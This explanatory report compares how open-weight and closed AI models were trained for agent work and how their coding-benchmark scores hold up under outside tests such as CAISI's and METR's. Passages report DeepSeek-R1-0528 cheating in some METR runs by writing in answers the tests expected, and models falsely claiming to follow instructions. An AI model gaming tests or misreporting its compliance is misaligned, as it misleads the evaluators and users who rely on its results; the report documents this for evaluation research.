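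The judge accepts this trajectory. In another attempt, the agent books the €35 carrier right after the error. The tulips would still arrive on Wednesday and within budget, but the judge rejects the attempt because the florist never agreed to the new price. Only the accepted trajectory becomes a training example, from which K2 can learn to ask for missing information and recover from a failed call.

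The example involves no real carrier or database, so its quality depends on the simulator and the judge. If the judge overlooks a mistake, K2 learns to repeat it. Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has inherent limits, and it used real software for programming.

### Kimi K2's reinforcement learning

For software work, Moonshot ran code in sandboxes, isolated environments where a mistake can do no damage. It turned a large number of GitHub issues and pull requests into tasks with automated tests, much as SWE-bench had done. Moonshot can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, but it does not say how many different software tasks it used.

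These tasks supply what developers call verifiable rewards, because the reward depends on whether the tests pass and not on a judge's opinion. Moonshot also used mathematics and logic problems with known answers, and instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. A separate check looks for cases where the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction.

K2 makes several attempts at each task. For each attempt, training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

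(*r* − *r̄* − τ log(*p* / *p*_old))²

Here *r* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average reward across all attempts at that task. The model gave the attempt probability *p*_old when generating it, and *p* is the attempt's probability under the updated weights. The positive constant τ limits how far the model moves in one round. The expression is zero when log(*p* / *p*_old) equals (*r* − *r̄*) / τ, so training should make an attempt more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

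If two of eight attempts at a software repair pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Moonshot therefore selected mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model could already solve them.

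When a program can't check the answer to a request, K2 acts as its own critic and compares its responses in pairs. Its rubrics reward clarity and relevance and penalise responses that open with flattery or explain how good they are. Because a model that grades itself could drift towards whatever it already prefers, Moonshot keeps retraining the critic on results from tasks with verifiable rewards, so that its judgements stay tied to some objective evidence. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the facts are uncertain, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong".

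It is unclear how much Moonshot also used the simulated tools in reinforcement learning. Its summary of this stage mentions real and synthetic environments, but its detailed account of the tasks covers mathematics, logic, instructions, factual faithfulness, programming and safety, and has no section on simulated tool use. Moonshot says the synthetic examples significantly improved tool use, but it published no ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the effect, so outsiders can't tell how much of K2's ability came from its 23,000 tools and how much from its larger base model or from reinforcement learning on code.

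### GLM-4.5: separate specialists merged into one model

Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report it wrote with Tsinghua University. Between pre-training and post-training, Z.ai added a phase called mid-training, which used smaller collections of text chosen for particular skills. One collection joined files from the same software project, along with related issues and pull requests, so that the model could learn how the parts of a project depend on each other. Another contained large numbers of synthetic agent trajectories, so GLM-4.5 was trained on examples of agent work before fine-tuning began.

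In post-training, Z.ai first made separate specialist models for reasoning, agent work and general chat. It trained each one on a small set of examples, then with reinforcement learning in its own field. Z.ai then distilled these specialists into a single model by having them produce millions of answers, filtering the answers and training the new model on them. Some answers included long reasoning and others had none, so the final model can think at length or reply at once.

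The examples of tool use came from a pipeline much like Moonshot's. Z.ai gathered real tools and used language models to simulate others, write tasks and attempt the tasks. It kept only the attempts that several judge models rated as successful. Z.ai gives no figures for tools or agent tasks and does not name the "existing" language models that produced the attempts.

Reinforcement learning for agents concentrated on web search and software repair, because a program can check the results of both. Software generated some of the search questions by chaining facts together, and people wrote others by picking details from several web pages and then obscuring some of them. If the model wrote a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt stopped and scored zero.

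Z.ai also trained tool calling separately, with two kinds of reward. The first scored single calls, giving a point only if the function name and every value exactly matched the expected call. This taught accurate formatting but gave no credit for a different call that would have worked equally well. The second scored whole tasks, which the model carried out with tools and sometimes with a simulated user. It gave a point only if the task was complete at the end, so the model could choose its own steps.

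Agent attempts are slow and vary greatly in length, which can leave expensive chips idle until the longest attempt finishes. Z.ai assigned some chips to making attempts and others to updating the weights, so both groups could keep running. Moonshot paused very long attempts and resumed them in the next round. Z.ai also saved time by alternating reinforcement learning with imitation. When progress slowed, it collected the improved model's attempts, trained a fresh starting model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning with harder tasks.

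The ablations in the report concern reasoning rather than agent work, and Z.ai ran the reinforcement-learning ones on a smaller model. In one of them, progress on competition mathematics levelled off when the model kept training on moderately difficult problems. Progress continued when Z.ai switched to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight but solved at least once in 512 attempts.

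### Qwen3-Coder: many software environments at once

Alibaba made Qwen3-Coder for programming from the start. It trained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. Alibaba used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to clean and rewrite the training data.

In post-training, Alibaba used what it calls long-horizon reinforcement learning. The model works on a software task over many steps, planning, using tools and reacting to the results, instead of writing an answer in one go. The main obstacle is that every attempt needs its own working copy of a software project with the right packages installed. Alibaba built a system on its cloud service that could run 20,000 of these environments in parallel, about twice the capacity Moonshot reported for K2. Like Moonshot's figure, this indicates how fast the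 model could gather experience, but not how varied that experience was.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2: thinking while using tools

DeepSeek gives the most detailed figures for agent tasks and the only ablation that addresses whether agent training transfers. Its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), treats V3.1 mainly as the starting point for V3.2. The final version of V3.1 could already read 128,000 tokens and had a reasoning mode. V3.1 probably went through training stages similar to V3.2's, because its final version shared a post-training strategy with V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025, and V3.2 kept V3.2-Exp's pipeline. The report gives no separate figures for V3.1's tasks or environments.

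In December 2025, the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening, according to DeepSeek's developers. They blamed open models' slow processing of long texts, too little computing power for post-training, and agents that coped poorly with unfamiliar tasks and instructions. They tried to fix all three problems in V3.2.

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 uses sparse attention instead. A small component called an indexer estimates which earlier tokens matter, and the main model attends to only 2,048 of them, or about one in 64 at the full length of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still processes every earlier token, but it needs far less computation than ordinary attention.

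To add sparse attention to V3.1, DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone to predict the existing model's attention, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model with the new mechanism on another 944 billion tokens. The result, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1 on a range of tests. Sparse attention reduced the computation needed for long agent sessions, in use and in training, but did not directly add skill.

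**Thinking between tool calls.** DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, deleted its earlier reasoning whenever a new message arrived. When DeepSeek tried the same approach with tools, the model had to work through the whole problem again after every call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and deletes it only when the user sends a new message. Even then, it keeps the record of tool calls and results.

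Some harnesses, including Terminus, pass tool results to DeepSeek's V3.2 as user messages, which makes the model lose its reasoning at every step. DeepSeek recommends switching off thinking in such harnesses. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 without thinking scored one point lower on SWE-bench Verified but 11.5 points lower on MCP-Mark, a test of tool use through the Model Context Protocol.

DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning. To teach its model to combine the two, it began with only instructions to call tools while reasoning. The model managed this only some of the time, but often enough for DeepSeek to reward the successful attempts through reinforcement learning.

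**Agent tasks.** The report counts 85,267 agent tasks for reinforcement learning:

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by language models |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Taken from GitHub |
| Problem-solving with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic | Written by language models |

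To build software-repair tasks for training, DeepSeek searched millions of GitHub issues with matching pull requests. An agent running on V3.2 installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. The tasks cover several programming languages, including Java and Go, whereas SWE-bench Verified covers only Python.

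To create training questions for web search, DeepSeek had one agent explore an obscure subject and write a question about it, then had several others try to answer it. Another agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept the question only if the intended answer was correct and all the other answers were wrong.

The general tasks are the most unusual, because an agent builds the whole environment. Given a category such as travel planning, it collects data from the internet into a database and writes tools to query it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution may use only the tools and may not read the database directly. The agent gradually makes the task harder, adding tools as needed and correcting the solution or the checker whenever the solution fails the check.

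In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. The limits on meals and tickets for the second day depend on the price of that day's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan. Grading by program is more dependable than grading with a judge model, as Moonshot did, but it excludes tasks whose success is a matter of opinion.

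DeepSeek then had V3.2 attempt every task up to 100 times and dropped those it never solved, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These tasks were hard even for closed models. In a random sample of 50, V3.2-Exp solved 12% on the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% and GPT-5 solved 62%.

Like Z.ai, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and used their output to train one combined model. The specialists covered mathematics, programming, logic, general agent work, agent coding and agent search. The combined model was slightly worse than each specialist in its own field until further reinforcement learning removed the difference. DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent work and human preferences together in this last stage, because a model trained on them one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and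 DeepSeek reports that performance kept improving as it increased post-training compute.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router could choose different experts for the same text when generating an attempt and when updating the weights, because the software for the two steps differs slightly. Training then adjusted experts that had not produced the attempt. DeepSeek recorded which experts were active during generation and used the same ones in the update, which it found crucial for stable training.

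### Kimi K2 Thinking: longer sessions at lower precision

Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November 2025, a few weeks before V3.2. The model also reasons between tool calls, and according to its announcement on the Kimi website, it can make 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help. In one case, it solved a doctoral-level mathematics problem by alternating between reasoning and tools 23 times.

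The announcement covers the model's numerical precision in more detail than its agent training. Developers often shrink a finished model by rounding its weights, a process called quantization. Rounding to 4 bits saves a lot of memory but introduces small errors, which Moonshot found often seriously harm models that write long chains of reasoning. It therefore applied the rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt to it. Only the experts' weights, which make up most of the model, are rounded to 4 bits.

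The lower precision roughly doubled the model's writing speed and reduced the download from about 1 terabyte to 594 gigabytes, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Moonshot also ran its published tests at this precision, so the scores apply to the version people download.

The same article lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot does not say which tasks it used to train K2 Thinking for such long sessions or how it graded them. Moonshot may have extended the K2 pipeline, but it published nothing to confirm this. As a result, of the models discussed here, K2 Thinking is the hardest for outsiders to assess for whether its scores reflect general skill.

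### General skill or practice for the tests

Much of the training material has the same form as the public tests. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all built software tasks from GitHub issues, pull requests and automated tests, the same method used to build SWE-bench. DeepSeek's rule for accepting an environment is almost the same as SWE-bench's rule for grading an agent, and its collection is more than ten times the size of the original test. In describing these tasks, none of the three companies mentions whether it left out the 12 Python projects that SWE-bench uses. Like BrowseComp, DeepSeek's set of search questions consists of ones that existing models had failed to answer. Moonshot based its tool-use pipeline on the one behind ACEBench, a tool-use test on which it also reports K2's score.

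SWE-bench scores still measure a useful skill, which models learn by repairing thousands of real faults. It is less clear how well the scores predict performance on tasks that take a different form, where the models have had less practice.

In an ablation, DeepSeek took the fine-tuned V3.2 and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone, with thinking switched off. It compared the result with the same model before this training and with V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only search and code. Training on the synthetic tasks substantially improved scores on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, another test of tool use through the Model Context Protocol, while training on only search and code did not improve them. DeepSeek adds that it did not use the environments or tools from these tests in V3.2's reinforcement learning.

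Practice with invented tools helped with unfamiliar ones, so the training taught more than the answers to particular tests. But all three tests consist of tool calling, as the synthetic tasks do, and skill at searching and coding did not improve performance on them. The general tasks that helped were only 5% of DeepSeek's collection. A model trained heavily on software tasks could therefore do very well on SWE-bench and still be a mediocre customer-service agent.

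Z.ai reports the opposite for GLM-4.5, saying that reinforcement learning on search and software repair also improved general tool use and results on Terminal-Bench. This may be because GLM-4.5 had already been trained on many kinds of agent work in mid-training and fine-tuning, so practice in two fields strengthened skills that carried over to others. Terminal-Bench tasks also resemble software repair, so a gain there is less surprising than one in customer service would be. Z.ai gives no figures for the effect, whereas DeepSeek plots its results. DeepSeek's comparison is imperfect too, because V3.2-Exp was trained separately and may have differed from the other models in more than its practice tasks.

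On balance, the evidence suggests that open models gained real but fairly narrow skills from training. These skills carry over to new tools and new tasks of a familiar kind, but less reliably to different kinds of work. DeepSeek likewise found in late 2025 that open models lagged markedly behind closed ones at generalising to new agent tasks. Closed developers publish far less about their training, so it is impossible to tell from these reports whether their models were trained on a wider range of tasks or just trained more.

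Z.ai's developers acknowledge that a model may overfit to well-known tests, so they wrote 52 new programming tasks and had experts work through them with GLM-4.5 and three rival models. They published the tasks and the full records of the attempts, which lets others check the comparison but also lets them train later models on this material.

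## Coding agents: developers' scores and outside tests

Of all agent tasks, software repair has the longest series of published scores, and open-weight developers trained their models for it on thousands of real GitHub issues. If that mostly trained the models to pass one kind of test, their scores should fall more than closed models' scores when outside groups run the tests and when the tasks are unseen.

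### The scores developers reported

Open models nearly caught up with closed ones on SWE-bench Verified between March and July 2025, then stopped gaining on them, according to developers' own figures.

| Release | Open-weight model | Score (%) | Best closed score at the time (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 38.8 | 62.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 23.5 |
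| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 65.8 | 72.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.9 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 69.6 | 72.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3.1 |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 64.2 | 72.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 8.5 |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.0 | 74.9 (GPT-5) | 8.9 |
| September 2025 | Kimi K2-0905 | 69.2 | 74.9 (GPT-5) | 5.7 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 77.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5.9 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1 | 80.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 7.8 |

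Moonshot AI, not DeepSeek, reported the March figure for an update of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot also collected the July to September scores for open models when it released K2-0905, an update of Kimi K2. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training a smaller coding model, lists the early scores for closed models, including 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The DeepSeek-V3 update was still ten points below that in March 2025.

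The jump in July probably came mostly from training, since all three of that month's models had been trained on agent tasks at large scale. From July to December, the best open score rose by 3.5 points and the best closed score by 8.2. DeepSeek's developers likewise wrote in December that the gap seemed to be widening.

These scores come from different harnesses. A developer usually tests its own model in a set-up it knows well and takes its rivals' scores from elsewhere. According to a copy of K2 Thinking's model card on the hosting service FriendliAI, Moonshot took results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from their makers' posts and public leaderboards, and ran only the missing tests itself. For some models, the choice of harness makes little difference on this test. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports scores between 72% and 74% in several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, though DeepSeek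 ran those tests itself and only on its own model.

### SWE-bench Verified in one harness

In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published SWE-bench Verified results for seven models. Four of them also appear with developers' scores above or in Moonshot's comparisons:

| Model | Weights | Developer's score (%) | CAISI's score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 72.5 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
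| GPT-5 | Closed | 74.9 | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 66.0 | 54.8 | 11.2 |

CAISI's scores are lower than the developers' for all four models, including the closed ones. CAISI (2026) attributes its generally low results on this test to its instructions to the model, its harness and its token limit, so a lower CAISI score is not evidence that a developer exaggerated. The useful comparison is the order of the models and the gaps between their scores.

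K2 Thinking's score fell the most between the developers' figures and CAISI's runs. It trailed Opus 4 by 1.2 points in the former and 10.5 in the latter. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 shrank from 5.3 points to 1.4, and a lead that small could easily be chance on a test of about 500 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap with GPT-5 changed little, from 8.9 points on the developers' figures to 8.2 on CAISI's. Opus 4 kept far more of its score than either of those two models. A model's developer predicts the size of the drop at least as well as whether its weights are open.

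K2 Thinking's large drop may be due to a token limit that stopped the model before it finished. Moonshot built it for long sessions with hundreds of tool calls, and it tends to write a lot. In DeepSeek's comparison of mathematics tests, K2 Thinking used about 24,000 tokens per problem on one competition, while GPT-5 used 13,000 for nearly the same score. This high token use is still a weakness for users who pay by the token.

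The same runs confirm that DeepSeek's models improved during 2025. DeepSeek-R1, released in January, solved 25.4% of the tasks, its May update R1-0528 solved 44.6%, and V3.1, released in August, solved 54.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the main American open-weight model of that summer, solved only 42.6%, well below V3.1.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which wants American models to lead. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". It reports that DeepSeek trailed most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. In a later table, CAISI credits K2 Thinking with advancing the open frontier and reports poor results for gpt-oss, so the numbers do not look tailored to support the secretary's claim.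 The table probably understates the gap at the time, because CAISI compared K2 Thinking, released in November, with closed models from May and August, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already available.

### Terminal work and the choice of harness

On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works by typing commands, a change of harness can reverse the order of two models. DeepSeek reports a score of 46.4% for V3.2 on version 2.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.8% and GPT-5 at 35.2%, but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54.2%. DeepSeek used Claude Code for that score because V3.2 loses its reasoning between steps in Terminus, the test's own simple agent. In Terminus with thinking switched off, V3.2 scored 39.3%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

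V3.2 does not match Gemini 3 Pro on either score. The higher score is relevant to a company that can choose its harness, while the lower one better reflects how the model performs in software built for something else.

K2 Thinking's results on the earlier version raise the same difficulty. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists it at 47.1%, against 43.8% for GPT-5 and 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot ran its own model with simulated tools but took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, where models run in a version of Terminus. On version 2.0, in DeepSeek's table, K2 Thinking scores 35.7%, half a point above GPT-5 and seven points below Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three models rank in the same order on both versions, so the result seems more reliable than the mix of harnesses would suggest. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a more difficult variant, K2 Thinking led or tied the other open models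 but trailed the closed ones, according to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*.

### Longer tasks: METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures coding agents by how long their tasks would take a person. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

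*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The model itself is usually much faster than the person.

In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. It ran each model eight times on 131 of its longer tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and also used a set of short tasks. The table compares four of these models, including R1-0528, with closed models from METR's earlier reports.

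| Release | Model | Weights | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 | 9–35 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 5 | 2–11 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Closed | 39 | 18–82 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 18 | 9–35 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 27 | 14–51 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 54 | 28–89 |
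| April 2025 | o3 | Closed | 92 | 46–169 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 31 | 13–64 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best closed models of late 2024. When R1 came out, the best closed model on the list had a time horizon less than 1.5 times as long as R1's. By the time R1-0528 came out, o3's time horizon was three times as long as R1-0528's. The gap was wider at an 80% success rate, where o3 could complete tasks of about 20 minutes and R1-0528 could complete tasks of under four minutes.

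R1-0528's results show the risk of relying on SWE-bench alone. In CAISI's runs, it scored 19 percentage points higher than R1 on SWE-bench Verified. On METR's tasks, its time horizon was 31 minutes, up from 27 for R1, a change far smaller than the margin of error. The update may have made DeepSeek's model much better at repairing Python projects without helping it much with other technical work of the same length. R1-0528 also tried to cheat more often than any other model in METR's study, in 15 of 1,048 runs. In some of these, it wrote in the answers that a test expected. None of the cheating attempts in the study received full marks.

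In November METR added K2 Thinking, with a horizon of about 58 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5, released three months earlier, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon is over three and a half hours, so the 58-minute figure is not comparable with newer ones.

On METR's tasks, K2 Thinking was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Yet on SWE-bench Verified, by the developers' scores, it was nine points ahead. Again an open model looks stronger on the popular test than on METR's tasks, as the sceptics would expect.

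METR's tests may understate what open models can do. METR spent only about one working day adapting its harness to each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and thinks a better harness might improve their performance considerably. It also has to rely on outside hosts to run open models, such as Novita AI for K2 Thinking, and a faulty host can lower the result.

The intervals are wide for closed models too. Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 days after K2 Thinking, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) stresses that it takes these error bars seriously. It calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and refitting the curve. A sample with harder tasks lowers every model's horizon, so two models may differ clearly even if their intervals overlap.

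*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that METR uses too few tasks. Only 14 of them take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 competed, so one or two extra successes there would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The post warns against using the figures to compare open and closed models. METR has also published descriptions of the tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so a developer could train on similar ones. One of the measure's creators replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were near the top of their own list of limitations.

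The objection is fair for exact figures, but it is weaker against a gap that was threefold for DeepSeek's models in the spring and slightly smaller for Moonshot's in the autumn. This large gap was between open models and the best closed model for this kind of work. The forum commenter tdko noted that METR measured another closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at only 39 minutes, not much above R1-0528.

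### Running a cheaper model several times

Open models are often cheap to run, which suggests a reply to all these comparisons: give the weaker model several tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

GPT-5 completes half of tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, a time horizon more than twice as long as K2 Thinking's. If K2 Thinking's success rate falls with task length as steeply as o3's does, it would complete about 31% of tasks of that length in a single attempt. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.69², or 52%, slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-5. With five attempts, it would be 84%.

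But attempts at the same task are not independent. A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, often because it lacks knowledge or an ability that the task requires. In METR's records, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it completes half of its attempts in the mixed third, its average is 50%, and the formula predicts 75% for two attempts. The true figure is 58%, and more attempts could not raise it above 67%, because extra attempts help only on the mixed third.

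The example would not hold if K2 Thinking's results followed a similar pattern. To use invented shares, suppose it always completes 21% of the tasks, has a 50% chance on another 20%, and never completes the remaining 59%. Its average is still 31%, but two attempts bring it to only 36%, and it can never exceed 41%. METR's records for individual tasks suggest such a pattern, because K2 Thinking fails almost every time on tasks beyond a certain length, including some that closed models sometimes complete. Whenever tasks vary in difficulty, using the average *p* in the formula gives too high an answer.

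Someone must also identify which attempt succeeded. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this, which a programmer choosing among five patches usually doesn't have. If a selector picks a correct patch with probability *s* when there is one, the overall chance of success is *s* times the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. If *s* is 80%, the 52% in the first calculation would fall to 42%, below GPT-5's single-attempt score, even if the attempts were independent.

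Moonshot tried the method on SWE-bench Verified with the original Kimi K2. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, K2 scored 65.8% with one attempt per task and 71.6% when it made several attempts and an internal scoring model chose the best. The 5.8-point gain left K2 1.1 points below Claude Sonnet 4's single-attempt score of 72.7%. If the attempts had been independent and the scoring model had always chosen a correct one when there was one, two attempts per task would have given 88%.

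Repeated attempts therefore help modestly. They work best when the model already has some chance of completing the task and there is an easy, reliable way to check the result, such as a good set of tests or a program whose output can be compared with the original. Closed models can use the same method, so a fair comparison would give both sides the same budget. The result would then depend on cost per task as well as skill.

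### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

By early 2026, SWE-bench Verified, the test central to most of these comparisons, was no longer a good measure of any developer's progress. OpenAI, which had selected the test's tasks, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures.

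OpenAI took the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not asked for. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original fix repaired three and the tests cover all of them.

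About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If they were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best closed models would then have little room to improve, while open models would still have some. Near that ceiling, the score gap shrinks even if the difference in skill stays the same.

Some models had memorized parts of the test tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these depend on a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three other models' recall over 15 turns of questions. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for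 word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the description and the fix from a task's identification number alone.

All three of these models are closed, so the leak of the test into training data was not limited to open models. OpenAI's check doesn't show whether open or closed models benefited more. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test of the same type. OpenAI found some leakage in that test too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

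Epoch AI, an outside tester, runs 484 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks itself. It upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026, so even its own scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### PortBench: a test that developers have not seen

CAISI had meanwhile built its own private software test, PortBench, in which an agent must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI scores the new version by the share of hidden checks it passes, so a partly working program gets partial credit. CAISI ran every model with the same basic agent and the same token limit.

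The table compares PortBench with CAISI's own runs of SWE-bench Verified. The figures with standard errors come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the others come from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
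| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the private one. The gap with Opus 4.6 grows from about 5 points to 16. Both increases are much larger than the margins of error, and they fit the view that familiar public tests make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. They also fit CAISI's broader finding that V4 Pro performed like a closed model about eight months older, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose put it level with models only two months older.

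GLM-5.2 shows the sharpest contrast between a developer's scores and an outside test. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI had recommended, Z.ai reported 62.1% for GLM-5.2 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Apidog's *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs* repeats these figures. On PortBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2, which also scored well below Opus 4.6. So when a developer reports that its open model beats a leading closed one, the result may not predict how the two compare on other kinds of work, even if it comes from a newer and cleaner test.

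The published scores hid a wide gap, but this does not prove that open developers inflated their scores more than others did by training for the public tests. Large drops on PortBench are common among closed models as well. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scores almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests. Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points behind it on PortBench. A simpler explanation for most of the table is that PortBench separates good models from very good ones and SWE-bench Verified no longer does.

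Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench's tasks, and rewriting a finished program is an unusual job that may suit some models better than others. Testing every model in the same plain harness may also miss abilities that a model shows in software built for it. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It ran the open models from their published weights on its own servers, used the settings their developers recommended, and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check its setup. A hosting fault is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

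Evidence on the models released since then is thinner, and most of it starts from the developers' own tables. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with its rivals on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published for it, which cover more than coding. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks and ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, for several coding tests. On the coding test DeepSWE, it compared K3's Kimi Code result with official leaderboard scores for most rivals. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also reports that K3 scored 67.3% in the leaderboard's harness, which is the better figure for comparing it with those models.

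KrASIA reports that in early results from FrontierSWE, an independent test, the coding gains of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 extend beyond the company's own evaluations. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training in longer and more realistic software environments. Such training could raise scores on familiar tests and little else, so the FrontierSWE results are some evidence of a broader improvement.

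## Tool calling and web search

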